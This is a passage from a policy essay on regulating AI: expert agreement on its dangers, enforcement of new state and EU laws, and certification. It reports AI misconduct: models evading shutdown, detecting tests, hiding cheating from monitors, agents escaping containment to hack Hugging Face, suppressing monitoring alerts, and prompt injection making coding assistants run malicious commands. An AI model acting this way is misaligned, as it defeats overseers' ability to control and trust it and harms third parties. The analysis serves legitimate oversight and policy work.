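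Treaties are also an imperfect guide to domestic law, because a country can refuse to join a treaty, whereas a national law binds a factory's owner with or without the owner's consent. A legislature can outvote an industry whose interests conflict with everyone else's, so conflicting interests probably hinder domestic regulation less than they hinder treaties.

### What remains of the three conditions

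The cases count against the claim that expert agreement is sufficient for regulation to work. Regulatory regimes failed even when governments understood the problem, and countries with access to the same research banned the same products decades apart.

The claim that the conditions are necessary is better supported but still looks too strong. By the Oslo-Seattle estimate, about one case in nine changed behaviour significantly even with poor knowledge, serious conflict and weak institutions. Reducing harm is harder than changing behaviour, so good knowledge may be closer to necessary for reducing harm. But Premise 2 is mostly untested, because a "well-understood" problem in these studies is not quite the same as one on which experts agree, and the joint analysis has no separate measure of agreement on the remedy.

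The evidence best fits the view that the conditions help, and that knowledge helps most when interests conflict. A legislator can treat the conditions as changing the odds that a rule succeeds. If a successful rule would prevent €100 million of harm, it is worth spending up to €95 million on a rule with a 95 percent chance of success, and still up to €11 million on one with an 11 percent chance.

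## Whether experts agree on AI's dangers and remedies

Experts agree much more about some of AI's dangers than about others. Almost nobody disputes that criminals use AI for fraud, while estimates of the chance that people will lose control of AI range from almost zero to almost 100%. A legislator who asks whether experts agree on "the risk of AI" will therefore get a misleading answer, and should ask about one danger at a time.

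| Danger | Agreement on the risk | Agreement on the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and sexual images | Strong that it is happening, weak on how much | Several partial remedies, none of them reliable |
| Cyberattacks | Strong that AI finds security flaws, weak on whether attackers or defenders gain more | Strong on fixing flaws faster, weak on restricting models |
| Help with biological weapons | Weak | Fairly strong |
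| Loss of human control | Very weak on how likely it is and when | Weak, because no known method is reliable |

### Panels and surveys

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, and the United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive one in 2027. The members said they broadly agreed with the findings, but none had to endorse every point, so the report may leave out some disputes, as the geneticists' 1956 report on radiation did. One of the panel's two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had also led an assessment by more than 100 experts, published five months earlier, and the panel relies on that assessment for several conclusions. The two documents are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than two independent ones would be.

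Surveys give a better idea of the spread of opinion. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, only about 15 percent of those it invited. It asked one randomly chosen group for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. A second group, asked for the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so many of these answers must have been rough guesses.

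Newer surveys are smaller or ask different questions. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in a study published in 2025, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Their views fell into two clusters: AI as a tool that people can control, and AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading the arguments might make them worry more, but people who already find the arguments convincing are also more likely to study them.

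In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, published in April 2025, 56 percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. All three surveys predate the models and incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what experts think now.

### Fraud and sexual images

Premise 1 comes closest to being met for AI-enabled scams and sexual deepfakes. Scammers clone the voices of relatives and company executives to get people to send money, and abusers turn ordinary photographs into pornography. The panel cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, and an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. Experts know that the problem is serious but not how large it is, because the first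 figure counts only what one organisation examined, the second is a much broader estimate, and victims are often too embarrassed to report the abuse or fraud.

The remedies all help a little. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised as AI-generated from about 11 to about 22 percent. Developers can put invisible watermarks in what their models produce, but skilled users can remove them. Developers can also keep sexual images out of the training data, which makes a model worse at producing new ones. None of this stops someone from privately running an older model that anyone can download. Detection also doesn't help a child whose classmates share a picture they already know is fake.

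Legislators can act against the people responsible without better detection tools. Fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster uses, and many countries already prohibit sexual images of children, including artificial ones.

### Cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic, one of the frontier AI developers that train the most capable general-purpose models, announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. The panel describes one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in a common video program for 16 years, and automated testing tools had run that part of the code five million times without detecting it. With help from advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

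Experts agree that AI is very good at finding software flaws, but they disagree about who benefits. The Firefox figures suggest that defenders do, since attackers can no longer use a bug once it is fixed. But hospitals and water companies often take months to install a fix, and an attacker needs only one flaw they have missed. Criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but it is hard to tell whether it has increased the total number of attacks, because better detection would also raise the number recorded.

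AI systems are also targets of attacks. The panel cites a study in which attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding assistants read, and got the assistants to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.

Nearly all specialists want software makers to fix flaws faster and defenders to get powerful models early. Restricting everyone else's access is more controversial, because a request to find a program's flaws looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the program's owner. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Officials acted while experts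 still disagreed about the balance between attack and defence, and the delay was short and easy to reverse.

### Biological weapons

The panel concludes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". Its members cannot say under what conditions AI might lead to a deliberately caused pandemic.

The evidence is mixed. In 2025 a model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Several developers added safeguards to their models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. But written tests do not measure whether someone has the manual skill and materials that such work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices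 attempted harmless laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

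Agreement on a remedy is stronger. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent a year if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests suggested that a model already had when the study came out.

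The same experts thought the risk would fall to 0.4 percent if AI developers built in safeguards and kept control of their models, and if companies that make synthetic DNA also screened their orders and customers. On these figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk a year, an expected loss of at least 1,200 lives (0.012 × 100,000), and the two measures would remove more than nine-tenths of that added risk.

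These estimates are guesses about an event that has not happened, so the decimal places mean little. But screening DNA orders is cheap and would also protect people from attackers who do not use AI. Like the primer in the window-sealant example, it looks worth requiring even if most of the worry about AI turns out to be wrong.

### Loss of human control

Loss of control means AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The expert panel behind the early 2026 assessment thought existing systems were not capable of this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help. The panel adds that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also warns that models can increasingly detect tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

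In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from environments their developers had believed to be secure. Sceptics could no longer say that all the evidence came from artificial experiments. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and hacked into companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack in July.

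The incidents show that agents can do serious, unwanted things in the real world and that leading companies can fail to contain them. They do not show that an AI system could keep people from regaining control, because people discovered and investigated what had happened. A sceptic can reasonably call this a failure of ordinary computer security. Someone more worried can reply that recovery was easy only because the agents were weak, and that each new generation is stronger. The incidents should therefore raise anyone's estimate of the risk of smaller accidents a good deal, and their estimate of the risk of a permanent loss of control by less.

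The incidents have changed political practice more than law. According to Hiscott and colleagues, members of Congress demanded urgent action, and the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it. In October, Rao (2026) reported in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that the White House was showing little interest in the growing calls for regulation.

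### Can developers make AI systems safe?

The main remedy for loss of control is alignment training, in which developers reward a model for behaving as they intend. But they can train it on only a limited set of situations and have to hope that the intended behaviour carries over to the rest. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

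Some training carries over to situations it did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

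These findings are compatible. Teaching a model reasons seems to carry over better than drilling it on answers, but nobody can yet predict reliably which training will work. The failure with test-like cases resembles California's furniture standard, which made foam better at passing a flame test without making sofas safer. Both results come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Lindsey's is more credible because Anthropic gains nothing from admitting that its training is unreliable.

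A second remedy is to catch bad behaviour instead of preventing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Monitoring therefore works best if developers don't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, which means giving up an easy way to make a model look better behaved. In another approach, described in the panel, researchers train a detector on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can't check such a detector unless the company gives them access to the model's internals.

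The panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, so premise 2 fails for this danger. It also failed for car exhausts in 1970, and the Clean Air Act still succeeded. But carmakers lacked only the engineering, while for AI much of the underlying science is missing too. A deadline for solving the control problem would therefore be a much bigger gamble than the Clean Air Act, unless the only penalty for missing it were that the model stayed unreleased, as with a medicine that fails its trials.

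### Wait for firmer evidence

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed a bill called SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. Casper and colleagues quote Newsom as wanting an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a small model used for something sensitive might be more dangerous, and that it could give people a false sense of security. But he supported delay less than people who quote the veto tend to suggest. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, asked academics for the report on frontier AI policy, and a year after the veto signed a narrower law based mainly on disclosure.

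The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and expect it to change society over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They consider estimates of the chance of catastrophe meaningless, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They want governments to collect better evidence and strengthen defences that work against many threats, such as computer security and public health. They oppose drastic measures like restricting who may build advanced models, because they think this would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

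The inconsistent survey answers strongly support their point about the numbers. The incidents of July 2026 weaken their point about slow adoption, because those incidents happened inside AI companies, before any cautious hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust the agents.

### Make rules that produce evidence

Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should meet a high standard of proof before adopting any policy that would be hard to reverse. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group set out what governments should do in the meantime:

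- encourage developers to test models before release, with help from outsiders;
- require large companies to disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to governments;
- track harm after release;
- protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits when they look for flaws in good faith;
- strengthen defences elsewhere, for instance among the suppliers that a weapon-maker would need.

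They also recommend "if-then" rules, which set in advance how the government will respond to certain evidence. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

Casper and colleagues worry that in practice, calls for evidence become a reason to do nothing, as they did with tobacco. They add that the existing evidence on AI systematically leaves out certain dangers. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can readily train a model to stop insulting a group of people, for example, but it may still associate that group with worse jobs, which is harder to detect. And a record of safe operation is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle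 *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Their solution is to separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 goals for process rules. Developers would have to register their most capable models, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same, report serious incidents and document how they could shut a system down. Governments would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals, and the US and Britain one each.

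The two groups' proposals overlap a great deal, although the groups sound like opponents. Both would hold back on rules that are hard to reverse and press ahead with testing, disclosure and incident reports. They differ mainly in emphasis, since Casper and colleagues want to make these duties compulsory now and distrust anything vaguer.

### Use the laws that exist

The writer Michael Lind thinks new laws written specially for AI are a mistake. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, modified where necessary, are adequate. He says that industry self-regulation and comprehensive AI laws both wrongly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, each of which already has its own regulators. He cites President Trump and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as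 unlikely allies who both think current law covers dangerous AI products.

Khan agrees with Lind less than this suggests. The post that Lind quotes also says that officials should pursue new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws". Still, Lind's approach suits faulty medical devices and fraud, where there is a victim, an offender and a broken law. It is much less suitable for a model that has no particular use yet. No medical or banking regulator was responsible for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were not a medical or banking product. Hugging Face could sue only after the damage was done.

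### Set binding limits now

Many researchers, however, want legal limits before the evidence is complete. In the article that Rao describes, one of the scientists known as the godfathers of AI argued that society should treat AI like medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Companies in those industries generally have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell or operate a product.

The most demanding recent proposal is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. This reverses premise 1, because experts would have to agree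 on safety before a company acts, rather than on danger before a government does. Disagreement among experts, which usually favours leaving a technology unregulated, would then favour the ban. Bengio's signature is also relevant to reading the two assessments he led, though neither recommends such a ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the fullest argument for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

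1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose exactly what a system will aim for.
2. They also cannot inspect a system well enough to find out.
3. A system much more capable than people, with aims that differ from theirs, would resist correction and would succeed.
4. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

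Lindsey's remarks and the panel's findings support the first two steps for today's systems. The third step, the most disputed, assumes that a large gap in ability opens before people have learned to limit what such systems can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence alone would give an AI that much power. The laboratory tests and the July incidents give the third step some support but are far from proving it.

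When the panel's report came out, UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026) presented it as a scientific basis for action. There is scientific evidence of AI's use in fraud and in finding software flaws, but the panel mostly reports that such evidence is missing for the dangers that would justify a ban.

### Where the positions part

Much of this dispute is about how quickly harm could become irreversible and how easily governments could undo a rule adopted too early. The timing model from the leaded petrol case shows how much these two questions matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on the most capable models would cost 100 units and prevent half of a possible harm of 10,000 units.

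| Harm that becomes irreversible while the government waits | Cost that nobody can recover if the danger is unreal | Chance of danger at which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | About 3 percent |
| 30 percent | 100 percent | About 6 percent |

The first row is close to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change and plenty of time to react. The second is closer to Bengio's. Two people who held these views would therefore disagree about the limit even if both put the chance of danger at 5 percent and did the arithmetic correctly. In the third row, a 5 percent chance is no longer enough to justify the limit, because the rule cannot be undone.

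If the harm is human extinction, it outweighs everything else in the formula, so even a tiny probability seems to justify any limit. This is a good reason to distrust the formula in that case, and part of why Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to use such probabilities. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability must still decide whether to set a limit, and if it sets none, it is acting as if the probability were below the threshold.

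When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model. The developer cannot take it back. If the model stays on the company's own computers, the company can restrict it again within hours, as long as people still control it. This suggests developers should meet a stricter standard before publishing weights than before selling access, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

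How easily a government can undo an early rule depends partly on how it writes the rule. The American gene-splicing guidelines were easier to relax than Europe's law on modified crops because one agency could revise them and they sorted experiments by danger. AI rules could copy both features. A legal threshold based on how much computing power a model needs has neither, unless an agency can update it. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where a badly chosen number would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

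The positions are closest on disclosure. A rule requiring companies to report their tests and accidents does not depend on experts agreeing about the risk, because its purpose is to find out how large the risk is. Such a rule also makes waiting more likely to produce evidence. With leaded petrol, waiting failed to do so for decades. Newsom, Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Casper and colleagues all support some version of a disclosure rule. Those who want binding limits also support one, though they consider it far from enough.

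Disclosure does require agreement on what to report, which is harder to reach for AI than for chimney smoke. Companies currently design most of the tests they report on, and an unsafe model can pass a test if it detects that it is being tested. Companies also have a reason not to investigate dangers too closely. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A duty to disclose known dangers could make this problem worse, because companies that know less would have less to disclose, so the law also has to require them to investigate.

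## Whether rules on AI can be enforced

At the end of 2026, binding rules for frontier AI developers are in force in California and the European Union, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely mainly on disclosure and leave developers to write most of their own safety plans. A regulator can easily check that a company has published a plan, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows it.

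### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and take in over $500 million a year. As the National Law Review summarises them, these companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally;
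- report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- refrain from punishing employees who report dangers.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. But the law does not specify how safe a model has to be. According to another analysis, for the California State Assembly (2025), the law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

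SB 53 is a management-based rule, and its defenders give the usual reasons for choosing one. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, since the companies hold most of the expertise.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write more detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, though the governor originally announced $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a similar law.

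The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced ones must notify the European Commission and must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their models pose. Most of them have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself, order changes, and fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, wherever the developer is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

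### Washington against the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but agencies can sue a state or withhold grants. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes EPIC's campaign against these moves. EPIC's claim that no president or agency can erase state AI laws is slightly too strong, because an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it that power.

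Congress could itself override the state laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

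Developers have made voluntary promises to the White House, including more internal oversight and independent audits. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version himself. Zuckerberg called the result "a start".

### Enforcement so far

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of the new laws, and California's SB 53 did not cover it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below the threshold for a compulsory report. Most of the incidents that must be reported under the law involve death, injury or catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke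 such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and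 redacted messages.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The case gives some support to Lind's view that existing laws are adequate, because an old law may cover an incident that a law written for AI did not. But the state sued four months after the attack and still says it lacks the details it needs.

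In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first investigation, into OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is likely to be a difficulty because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. If the exemption applies, Europe's strongest powers do not cover the stage at which the attack happened.

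### Would the fines deter anyone?

Deterrence requires the expected penalty to exceed what a firm saves by breaking the rule. OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of roughly $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. The leading developers have grown since, so fixed fines are now an even smaller share of their revenue.

Suppose this developer skips a safety test it promised in its framework and so releases a model one month early. If the model adds 10 percent to revenue, the early release brings in an extra $20 billion × 0.10 ÷ 12, or about $167 million.

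| Law | Highest fine for one violation | Share of yearly revenue | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005 percent | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or perhaps $3 million for repeat violations | 0.005–0.015 percent | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover, here $600 million | 3 percent | 28 percent |

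The developer earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. California would have to prove 167 separate violations to cancel the saving. A bill in the US Senate would go further, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Even at the maximum fine, a single violation would have to continue for nearly two years before the fines matched the saving.

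The state fines look more reasonable for missed paperwork. If a company would save $400,000 in staff time by not filing its reports, a $1 million fine deters it whenever the chance of punishment is above 40 percent. But a company that hides an incident is usually trying to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits, which can cost far more than staff time.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little, because skipping a demanding test violates the law only if the company had committed to running it. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, because customers and journalists can compare them.

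The older laws may be more frightening. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against OpenAI's two legal entities, the penalty would be at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But courts can also count misleading statements to customers as violations. A California judge did this in a 2020 case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, and the company owed $302 million after an appeal. A court can also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might cost more than any fine.

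Europe's strongest threat is its power to restrict sales. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it $4 billion. Even a 5 percent chance of exclusion would mean an expected loss of $200 million, which is more than the $167 million. But as with closing a factory, the threat works only if the company believes the regulator would carry it out, and many European businesses would object to losing the product.

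### What a regulator can observe

Regulators can check whether a developer has a framework and files reports, but they depend on developers for most information about what happens inside the companies. Developers can also miss incidents. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI learned of the July attack when Hugging Face told it days later.

In another incident, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the incident in a suit against five frontier developers. A false tip would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Even if it did, the 15-day reporting deadline would start only when the developer discovered it, so a company with poor monitoring could miss incidents and still comply. A reporting deadline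 therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

Outside evaluators can see more, but only as much as the company allows. Duball reports that OpenAI worked with the outside auditors METR and Redwood Research when it reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

Companies have a fair reason to keep some findings from the public, since rivals could use them. A regulator could read the full findings in confidence, as drug regulators do with trial data.

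Test results are also limited evidence, since models can increasingly detect tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, but a model may learn to do so without anyone at the company intending it, so an honest developer can report a misleading result. Monitoring models at work has limits too. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

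### Auditors inside the company

Several proposals would give outsiders more access to AI companies. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes one that would station independent auditors at the companies building the most advanced models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept resident inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s, and it limits how long each one stays at a site so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

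An auditor who works inside an AI company can see abandoned tests, ignored warnings and unreleased models. The auditor can also ask staff questions that would never occur to someone reading a report. But the experiment in Gujarat suggests that the accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. People with the skills to do these audits are also scarce, and many of them work for the developers or hope to.

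Developers worry about their secrets, and some have strictly enforced confidentiality. Duball cites a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for outside reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its procedures. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell auditors. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not clearly protect those who report them to a private evaluator.

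Other bills would limit development directly. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two that California legislators introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of a company's computing power that it can spend on AI research and require minimum spending on safety. Mowshowitz supports both, but admits that a year ago SB 27 would have seemed too likely to go wrong. An inspector could probably use a company's accounts to check that it met the spending minimum. The limit on computing power is harder to check because the same chips serve customers and run experiments, and the company decides how to label each job.

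### Certifying a failure rate

A stricter approach is statistical certification. A developer would have to show before release that its model fails in a specified way less often than some limit, with a stated level of confidence. The regulator would proceed roughly like this:

1. Define the failure, such as breaking into a computer system without permission.
2. Set a limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 tasks.
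3. Have an independent body draw tasks at random from the kind of work the model will do.
4. Approve the model if it passes enough of them.

If a model passes about 3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000 tests without failing, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 tries. This is practical for AI, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Driverless cars are harder to test. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

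Certification would give the regulator a result to measure, which today's laws mostly lack. It would also let experts who disagree about the risk of extinction agree on a limit for ordinary failures. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model breaks into a system in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, ten times the limit, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, it behaves as it would in real use in only 300 of the 30,000. The expected number of failures is then 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3, so the model has about a 74 percent chance of showing none and being certified.

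Auditors could reduce this problem by sampling records of real work instead of setting tests, much as Europe added road tests after the Volkswagen scandal. But that requires access to customers' data and only works once people are using the model.

Random sampling is also a poor measure of security against attackers, who search for the one request in a million that gets past the safeguards. It cannot rule out very rare disasters either. Showing that a model causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a billion tasks would take about 3 billion tests, with a reliable way to recognise a near-catastrophe in each. And developers change their models often, so the certified version may soon be out of use.

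In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a more ambitious approach, in which developers would prove mathematically that a system stays within safety limits, using a formal model of the world it acts in. A proof would avoid the problem of systems recognising when they are being tested. But it is only as reliable as the model of the world behind it, and nobody has one that covers human behaviour or the whole internet. The method looks more promising for narrow systems, such as the controls of a power grid.

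### Rules that hold across borders

A developer that faces strict rules in one country may move its work to another, as happened with CFCs before trade restrictions took effect. Europe partly addresses this by applying its rules to anyone who sells there, but it has little control over a model that a foreign company or army uses only at home.

An international agreement could narrow that gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is seeking a global deal on AI after the US midterm elections, and Smith thinks the election results could bring the US and Europe closer together on AI. One possible forum is the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or courts, so enforcement would depend on whether each government was willing to check its own companies.

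People who think international oversight is feasible point to hardware. Only a few companies train the most capable models. They need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which satellites can see, and chips that a handful of firms design and manufacture. CFCs were easier to control than the wildlife trade for the same reason. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to use this:

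1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer reruns parts of the training to show that its records account for them.

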